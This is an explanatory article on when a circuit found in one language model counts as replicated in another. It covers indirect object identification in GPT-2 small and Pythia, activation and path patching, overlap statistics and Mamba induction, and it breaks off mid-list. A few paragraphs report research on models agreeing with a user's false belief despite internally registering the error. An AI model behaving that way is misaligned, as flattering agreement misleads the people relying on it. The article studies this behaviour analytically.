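# When a circuit found in one language model counts as replicated in another

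## Circuits, and what it means to look for one in a second model

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies circuits, is the attempt to reverse-engineer the procedures that trained networks carry out. Researchers usually find a circuit in one model, after much manual work, and then want to know whether other models have it too. Rai, Zhou and colleagues point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) that many studies of circuits used only toy or small models. If circuits recur, the findings carry over to models that nobody has analysed; otherwise, each new model needs its own investigation.

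### Components and the stream they share

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

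The components that add to the stream are MLP blocks and attention heads. An MLP block processes each token's stream separately. An attention head moves information between tokens. It "attends" to a position in the text, reads part of the stream there, and writes it into the stream at the current position. Each attention layer has several heads, which run independently and in parallel.

Components only add to the stream, so a head in layer 8 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it. An edge between two components means that the later one can read the earlier one's output in this way. Components and edges form a graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied image-recognition networks and used finer nodes called features, which are directions in a layer's activity that correspond to something recognisable,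 such as a curve. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used whole attention heads, and many later studies of language models also use components as nodes.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their task was indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured success mainly by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The subtraction cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as the expectation that a person comes next. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes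 the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The labels below give layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Role in the John and Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record on the word after the first "John" that "John" came just before it |
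| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred already |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send much the same signal by another route, attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
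| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" in the same way but lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

Together, the heads list the names, remove the one that occurs twice (John) and output the one that is left (Mary).

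The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one carrying the repeated name and the other the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with those the heads produce on specially built sentences, and found that the logit difference was roughly $2.31P + 0.99T$. Here $P$ is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed name signal. So the heads mainly pass on the name's position, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

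Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Removing every MLP block after the first destroys the behaviour, but their account doesn't explain the MLPs' role, which they left for later work. They tested the 26 heads against formal criteria, and the circuit failed the hardest tests.

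### Patching and ablation

The basic tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used software library TransformerLens, gives figures for a pair of IOI prompts on GPT-2 small.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above, in which John gives the bag. The researcher saves what every component outputs. Mary's logit exceeds John's by 3.337.
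2. In the counterfactual run, one word changes: Mary now gives the bag, so the right answer is John. Mary's logit minus John's is now −3.202.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the counterfactual sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of a single head, say 9.9, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The score for that head is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

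$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

The gap here is 6.539. If the patched run favored neither name, the head would score 3.202 / 6.539, or about 0.49. When the third run is repeated for all 144 heads over eight such prompts, the heads that stand out are 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle, and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end. All of them are in the table. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) still uses the same three runs and score, applying them to models that count the letters in a word.

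Copying can also go the other way, from the counterfactual run into the clean one. Copying from clean to counterfactual shows which components suffice to restore the answer, while this second direction shows which ones the model needs to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions can identify different components. Suppose component C works only when both A and B deliver the right input. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still wrong, so the first direction misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the second direction finds both. If C needs only one of the two, as with a name mover and its backup, the second direction misses them instead.

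Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to find those components. It changes the output of one head, the sender, only in the input to a chosen later component, the receiver. They first run the model on the IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both. In a third run, on the IOI sentence, they give the sender its value from the other sentence, hold every other attention head at its original value, and record the receiver's resulting input. In a fourth run, they give the receiver that altered input and let the rest of the model run normally. If the logit difference drops, the connection between sender and receiver matters. Working backwards from the output, they found first the name movers, then the heads that direct the name movers' attention, then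 the heads that supply input to those.

An edge diagram is a hypothesis, and a simple one can leave much of the behavior unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and tried it on induction heads in a two-layer model. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do nothing. The simplest hypothesis about the wiring explained 28.2%, and a version with extra paths explained 48.6%. Testing edges one at a time is also slow in large models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes a common shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

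Ablation means overwriting a component's output so that it no longer contributes, and the effect depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is crude because later components may rely on the usual average level of what they receive. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set but keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over the sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of the answer.

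### Rerunning an experiment and moving to another model

"Replication" here covers several quite different kinds of study. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. These three properties provide a convenient way to sort the kinds of replication.

Rerunning the experiment on the same model changes none of the three. It tests the method and the original researchers' work, and the result can still be unclear. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the prompt for IOI in GPT-2 small: replacing the second "John" with the other name, and adding random noise to it. Measured by the probability of the right answer, the name swap detected one of the three name movers and three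 of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. All the detected heads were in the published circuit, but each method missed several of its heads. Because the model was the same throughout, the difference came from the method, and a mismatch between two different models may too.

Models in the same family can differ in random seed, which changes the starting parameters, or in size, which also changes the architecture, though usually only its dimensions. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a suite of openly released models. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in every size, after roughly two billion tokens, but their location in the network varied much more. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the one they had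 studied, and found that a small set of heads again wrote directly to the output. However, not all of those heads attended to the two names, so the circuit may already differ one size away.

Cross-family replication looks for the circuit in a separately developed line of models, where the architecture, starting parameters and data may all differ. The tokenizer often differs too, so a name that is one token in the source model may be two in the target. Success is better evidence that the circuit reflects something general about language models or about the task, but failure is harder to interpret because so much has changed at once.

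### What could make two circuits the same

The obvious check, looking up head 9.6 in the second model, is useless. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes an attention layer as a sum over its heads:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

$X$ is the residual stream, the softmax term determines where head $i$ attends, and the remaining factors determine what it copies. Swapping all the weights of head 6 with those of head 9 leaves the sum unchanged. Training doesn't favour one numbering over another, so there is no reason to expect a name mover to have the same head number even in two models of the same architecture trained from different seeds. Layers have a fixed order, but models differ in depth, so layer 9 is late in a 12-layer model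 and early in a 48-layer one.

Comparing raw weights works little better. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the matrices inside a head can change in compensating ways without affecting its behaviour, because only certain products of them matter. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's output unchanged.

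The literature has no agreed definition of "the same circuit." Trott lists five respects in which components might correspond across models: what they do, where they sit, when in training they emerge, how they relate to other components and which region of weight-space they occupy. Trott treats the first as the minimum for correspondence. None of the five covers whether the models compute the answer by the same procedure, though many readers arguably take a replication to show this.

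A match between circuits can be judged by three standards. A structural match requires corresponding components in corresponding places, with the same connections. Olah and colleagues had something like this in mind when they asked for the same weight structure in each model. A functional match requires that components play the same roles and that intervening on them has the same effects, wherever they are in the model. An algorithmic match requires only that both models carry out the same procedure, whichever components they use.

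A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a target model might solve IOI with duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads but no induction heads, all at different relative depths from those in GPT-2 small. It would fail the structural standard but arguably pass the functional one. Another model might gather every name at the final token and then use an MLP block to erase the repeated one, a design the TransformerLens tutorial considers before turning to the one GPT-2 small uses. This model lists the names, removes the duplicate and outputs the rest, so its algorithm matches at that level of description, but none of its heads does the job of an S-inhibition head. The match may disappear if the algorithm is described in more detail, with the pointer to a position as one of its steps.

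The standards therefore differ on whether the wiring must match if the roles do, whether the roles must match if the procedure does, and how finely to describe a role or a procedure. Under any standard, researchers must also decide how much of the target model's behaviour the circuit must account for, whether backup heads must reappear, which changes to the prompt the circuit must respond to, and when a failed search means that the circuit is absent rather than that the method missed it.

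## The view that the same parts and wiring must recur

The best argument for requiring a structural match is that other people can check it. If a researcher lists the heads and edges of a circuit in the target model, anyone with the weights can patch them and measure the effect. The claim that both models "list the names and drop the repeated one" is much harder to refute, because it fits almost any model that gets indirect object identification (IOI) right.

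The other argument is that tools such as probes (small classifiers that read information from a layer's activity), patches and edits have to be applied at a particular place in a model. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 constructs of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust. For each construct, such as a loop, Wilam collected the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it, then removed those that also responded to the bare keyword in a string or comment. Ranking the constructs by the share of neurons left gave fairly similar orders in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But that share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that anyone using a technique tied to a layer number must find the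 right layer again in each model.

Wilam's sets of neurons have no edges, so they are circuits only in a loose sense, but heads would have the same problem with layer numbers. A tool built for the source model won't work in the target model unless the components are in the same locations. This is a good reason to report a circuit's location, but a weaker reason to call a circuit in another location a different circuit, since someone who finds the new location can still use the tool.

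Few researchers treat structure as the only standard. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of verb agreement across languages, examines the heads' roles within each model and never compares head positions across architectures or checkpoints. Still, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues observe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that studies of circuit consistency often judge similarity mainly by how many parts the circuits share. For example, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the overlap of components and edges to argue that models reuse the same parts for different grading tasks while routing information differently.

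### Where a head sits and when it appears

Trott's five axes of correspondence help to separate what a structural match involves. Each supports a different kind of claim about two or more models:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do X exist in all of these models |
| Positional | Heads that do X sit about halfway through each model |
| Developmental | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
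| Relational | Heads that do X sit in the layer right after heads that do Y |
| Configurational | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight-space |

For a structural replication, circuits must match on the positional and relational axes, and a strict reader might add the configurational one. Induction heads do well by this standard. According to Trott, earlier studies found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and always paired with previous token heads.

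Trott's experiment on previous token heads bears on two of these axes, position and timing. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through the 36 Pythia models (nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters) at 16 points in training. Each head's score was the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it.

These heads developed at similar points in training across models, and a single curve fitted to training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Trott also compared the curves of individual models and found an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two different sizes. The larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

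Even in the smallest model, which has only six layers, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads tended only weakly to form in the middle layers. The results for position changed when Trott scored heads by the ratio of previous-token attention to attention on the token itself, but the results for timing did not.

This is a problem for a strict structural standard. The models within each size shared an architecture and training data, and the heads are about as simple as attention heads get, yet they moved by a layer when only the seed changed. A test across families that required the same layer would probably reject almost everything. But Trott measured only where heads attend, without intervening on them, so some may contribute little to the model's predictions. The experiment also didn't examine wiring. Trott treats agreement in position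 or timing as a reason for more confidence, not as a requirement.

Matching by relative depth is a looser test than matching by layer number. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares attention profiles, built by measuring each head over 170 documents and sorting the heads into ten bins from the first layer to the last. The average correlation between two models' profiles was 0.78 within a family, 0.82 across families with the same architecture, and 0.37 across architectures. The correlation fell to zero when the researchers shuffled each model's heads first. So position may carry over to another family reasonably well if the architecture is the same.

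### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. It divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, but even random circuits usually score above 0. Suppose two models have 144 heads each, and a random circuit of 26 heads is drawn from each model. If the circuits are compared by head number, each head in the second has a 26 in 144 chance of being in the first, so they share $26^2/144 \approx 4.7$ heads on average. The union then has about $52 - 4.7 = 47.3$ heads, and the index is about 0.10.

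More generally, if each circuit contains a fraction $p$ of the model's components, the chance level is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for circuits that keep 1% of the model and 0.33 for circuits that keep half of it, so a Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing the circuits' sizes. Other measures have their own chance levels. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses average precision to score rankings of the same 144 heads against the 26 in the IOI circuit, and a random ranking scores about 0.18.

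The number of heads that two random circuits share follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they learned in training, uses this distribution to calculate an exact probability for each overlap. In the 26-head example, two random circuits share eight or more heads about 6% of the time and nine or more (an index of at least 0.21) about 2% of the time.

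That calculation assumes that a random circuit's heads could be anywhere in the model, but the heads in real circuits tend to cluster in certain layers. Half of the 26 IOI heads are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. If the random circuit has as many heads in each layer as the real one, the expected number of shared heads rises from 4.7 to 7.2, and the index from 0.10 to 0.16. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads used for two tasks in the same model, going along with a user's false belief and judging whether a statement is true. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, against about one expected by chance. To account for clustering, Pandey also ran a stricter test that shuffled heads only within their own layers, and the overlap stayed significant in all eight models tested this way.

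Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so researchers need another way to pair heads. If they pair by depth, letting each head in one circuit match any unmatched head in the same layer of the other, a random 26-head circuit in a model the shape of GPT-2 small would match about 16.7 of the IOI circuit's heads. This raises the chance level from 0.10 to 0.47, and a random circuit with the right number of heads in every layer would score a perfect 1. Wider bins of relative depth would raise the chance level further.

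Pairing by role seems more sensible, and even within one model it can find matches that pairing by head number would miss. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, the signal head 3.2 carries on one ordering of the IOI names closely matches the signal head 4.7 carries on the other. The chance level now depends on how many heads in the target model fit the role. If only 5 of its 144 heads do, a random set of 26 will include at least one of them about 64% of the time. A looser definition of the role, or a lower cutoff on a similarity score, raises that probability further. Previous token heads turn up in Pythia models of every size Trott tried, so finding one in a target model is weak evidence that the model has the IOI circuit.

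Small choices in the procedure can matter more than any of this. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. The two models' top ten heads had a Jaccard index of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03. They also compared groups of connections and got 0.163, hardly above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

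The index also depends on whether researchers count components or edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits for different tasks and found an index of at least about 0.25 for every pair when counting components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 when counting edges. A claim about wiring needs the edge figure, which is usually lower.

### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether circuits that differ in structure also work differently. They kept the model and the task fixed, changed only how common the words in the prompt were, and compared how the resulting circuits worked.

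Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's edges and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. An edge is removed by replacing its value with the one from a prompt where the repeated words are random. They obtained 75 circuits, using five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions, and three fresh sets of prompts for each combination.

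The circuits were good by the usual measures. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band, and deleting any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

The circuits also looked specialised. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. Edges present in all five conditions made up 65.5% of the total in the smallest model but only 15.4% in the largest. From these results alone, a researcher might well have concluded that larger models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

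Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured accuracy on that band and the others. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so edges found only for rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

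How much performance the shared core of edges recovers depends on how the core is defined. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The larger models seem to have several workable routes, and ACDC does not always keep the same one.

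Repeating the search within a single band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions, yet circuits tested on another extraction's prompts kept 99% to 101.7% of their accuracy.

The team also checked the models without using the circuits, by copying the residual stream at the final token from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, copying at the most effective layer made the output follow the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

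Two results fit less well. Edges kept a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared under zero ablation, but that intervention left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little advantage left to detect. Transfer was also asymmetric. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That seems plausible, and the pattern reversed in four of the five models on a second task where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

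The second task was to choose "is" or "are" for a subject followed by a distracting noun. The results for another 75 circuits were similar. Edges specific to one band kept 94% to 99% of their benefit on the other bands, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated extractions. Circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band in only one model, which had 410 million parameters, and that advantage was 1.9 points.

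### Testing the wiring itself

Such results are easy to miss partly because of how researchers usually test a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal values, and every other edge carries a value from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit can send its normal output along all its edges. For example, if the circuit's only edge out of head 3.0 goes to head 7.3, every later component still receives 3.0's normal output in the source-level test.

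Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the strict core both ways. Its accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a set of edges look almost complete even when those edges mostly fail on their own.

Source-level scores can't establish a structural match, because two circuits with the same sending components but entirely different edges would get identical scores. A researcher who claims that the wiring recurs in a second model needs to test the edges.

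To check whether their methods would find "the same computation" whatever they were given, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two routes to an answer. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the opposite, so the two rules depended on different parts.

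The same pipeline detected the difference in all six. Circuits for one rule overlapped at 0.789 across repeated extractions, while circuits for different rules overlapped at 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the copying result a good deal more convincing. However, a tiny transformer trained on a two-way switch is an easy case, and two mechanisms in a large model might be much harder to tell apart.

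The experiments show that different edges can perform the same function, but they don't test whether this holds between models from different families. All the pretrained models were Pythia models, and each comparison was between circuits in the same model. ACDC also keeps or drops an edge for all token positions at once, so two circuits that used an edge at different positions would look the same.

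### What to compare the overlap with

A low Jaccard index between two models therefore doesn't show that they use different mechanisms. Part of the difference may come from the search, which can return quite different edges from one model on one task. The natural yardstick is the overlap between repeated extractions in a single model, with chance at the other end of the scale:

$$\frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{repeat}} - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

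This measure is 1 when circuits from two conditions differ no more than two extractions from the same condition do, and 0 when they overlap no more than random circuits do. The table shows the measure calculated from Bayat Makou and colleagues' figures. For the Pythia rows, the chance level is calculated from the circuits' average size. "Benefit kept" is the gain from condition-specific edges on other conditions, divided by the gain from those edges on their own condition.

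| Comparison | Repeated extractions | Different conditions | Chance | Rescaled overlap | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Word frequency, Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 93% |
| Word frequency, Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 96% |
| Word frequency, Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Word frequency, Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 97% |
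| Copying or memory, small models | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0.14 | 0.11 | none |

In the largest Pythia model, word frequency explains almost none of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands, because their similarity is 0.366 and two extractions from the same band reach only 0.385. The two-route models do have a real gap between these two measures. Structure is therefore informative here, provided that the comparison allows for how much the search varies.

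To use this across families, a researcher would extract the circuit several times in each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. The rule for pairing components, by depth or by role, should be the same for all three quantities. Otherwise a lenient rule could raise the overlap between models without raising the baseline it is compared with. The discovery method should also stay the same. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits from two methods on one task overlapped less (0.23) than circuits from one method on two tasks (0.56).

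Sometimes repeated extractions from one model will score too close to random circuits for the scale to be useful. Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on the same sparse model and got an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Repeated runs of one algorithm may also understate how much equally good circuits can differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "strong" non-uniqueness as two circuits in one model both preserving performance on a task while sharing few edges. If that is common, a fair comparison would have to include circuits from searches designed to find alternatives.

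High overlap needs the same caution, because the same heads can do different things. Pandey found that the heads shared by the two factual tasks also ranked highly when models agreed with a user's opinion on a matter with no right answer. But in the opinion task, these heads wrote to the residual stream in a direction almost unrelated to the one they used for factual errors. Setting the heads shared by all three tasks to zero made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with opinions and Llama-3.3-70B slightly less likely.

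## The view that roles and causal effects must match

Someone who knows that GPT-2 small has name mover heads will probably want to know whether another model also has heads that attend to the right name and copy it, and how removing those heads changes the answer. The layer they are in matters much less. The functional standard therefore compares roles and causal effects and ignores location.

Requiring the same heads can be too strict even within a single model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do IOI. A test that required the same heads would have found that the later checkpoint did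 not replicate the earlier one's circuit.

### Testing for the IOI circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues set out an early and fairly explicit functional test. They used path patching to work out the IOI circuit by hand in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then turned the result into measurements they could repeat at other checkpoints and in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

A head had to meet two conditions to count as part of the circuit. It had to score above 10% on the test for its role, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. The role tests were as follows:

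- For name movers, they took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP block, and calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of samples in which the name is then among the five highest-scoring tokens.
- Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word that is already in the text and that earlier layers strongly predict. The test removes everything else the head does and measures how much of its effect survives. The score is $1 - D_{\text{kept}}/D_{\text{ablated}}$, where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is how far the model's predictions move when only the copy suppression is left, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is how far they move when the whole head is mean-ablated.
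- S-inhibition heads had to pass three checks. Ablating their position signal had to reduce the logit difference by way of the name movers, reduce the name movers' attention to the right name, and increase their attention to the repeated one.
- Induction and duplicate token heads needed above-average attention scores on repeated sequences, and the team also inspected their attention patterns by eye.

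The 10% cut-off is lenient. A head that copies one name in nine counts as a name mover, and a head can count as a copy suppression head even when nearly 90% of its effect is something other than copy suppression. Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same ones at every checkpoint still shows how much the model has changed.

Finding heads with the right roles doesn't show that they do most of the work, so the team also calculated a ratio for each step of the algorithm:

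$$R = \frac{\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{classified heads}} |E(h)|}{\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{all heads}} |E(h)|}$$

Here $E(h)$ is the effect on the logit difference of patching head $h$ along the route in question.

| Step | Classified heads | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate token heads | Through the S-inhibition heads |
| Steer attention away from it | S-inhibition heads | Through the name movers |
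| Output the remaining name | Name movers, negative name movers and copy suppression heads | Directly to the logits |

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly level through training, even as heads joined and left the circuit. If heads with no known role had taken over a step, its ratio would have fallen.

This is good evidence that the three steps persist within Pythia. It's less clear how high the ratio should be to count as a replication. A step with a ratio of 55% gets 45% of its measured influence from heads nobody has explained, and those heads could be doing something that isn't part of the GPT-2 circuit.

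### What matched and what didn't

Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family, but GPT-2 small allows a comparison with another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the heads of the Pythia-160M circuit by role. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads.

| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.6 |
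| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | none |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.1 |
| Copy suppression that lowers the right name | not a separate class | 9.5 |
| Copy suppression that lowers the wrong name | none | 8.9 |

The roles appear in a similar order from early to late layers, but the individual heads differ. Head 10.7, for example, makes the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small but copies it in Pythia-160M.

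Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads, whereas the larger Pythia models do. The ratio for the first step can't show this difference, because it counts induction and duplicate token heads together. Counting them together may be reasonable, since the two kinds of head send much the same signal in GPT-2 small. But then the claim is only that the step recurs, and anyone reporting a replication needs to specify whether they also mean that every role does.

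Copy suppression heads are a harder case. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right name and so hurt performance, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help overall. There, the model already predicts both names strongly before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Pythia-160M has both a head that helps and one that hurts.

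The path patching ratio uses absolute effects, so it doesn't distinguish heads that raise the logit difference from heads that lower it. Suppose that the name movers add 2 to the logit difference, the copy suppression heads change it by 1, and all the unclassified heads together account for another 1. The ratio is 3/4, or 75%, whether copy suppression raises or lowers the logit difference, but the classified heads contribute a net 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The rule that ablation must lower the logit difference would exclude harmful heads, but the paper's appendix counts negative name movers.

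A head with the opposite effect counts as a match if its role is the operation it performs, but not if its role is what it contributes to the task. In both models the head finds a word the model already predicts and makes it less likely, and only its input differs. The functional standard requires the same effects as well as the same role, so the stricter answer seems right. Anyone who used the GPT-2 circuit to predict the effect of removing head 8.9 from Pythia would get the direction wrong. But the operation does recur, so it would be better to record the operation as present and the effect as reversed than to simply list the head as missing.

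### Models without attention heads

The advantage of the functional standard is clearest when the target model isn't a transformer. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads to match with a transformer's. It is a state space model, which keeps a running state at each layer and updates it token by token. Before each update, a short convolution blends the current token's values with those of the previous three.

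Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters that used the same tokenizer and training data. They looked at induction: after a random sequence containing A B and later A again, the model should predict B. In a transformer, an induction head at the second A finds the record that a previous token head left at B, and copies B. They used path patching to trace the equivalent route in Mamba:

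1. They altered the running state of one layer at a time, just before the second A, using a run in which B had been another token. At layer 17 this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two As. No other layer changed it by more than 2.2.
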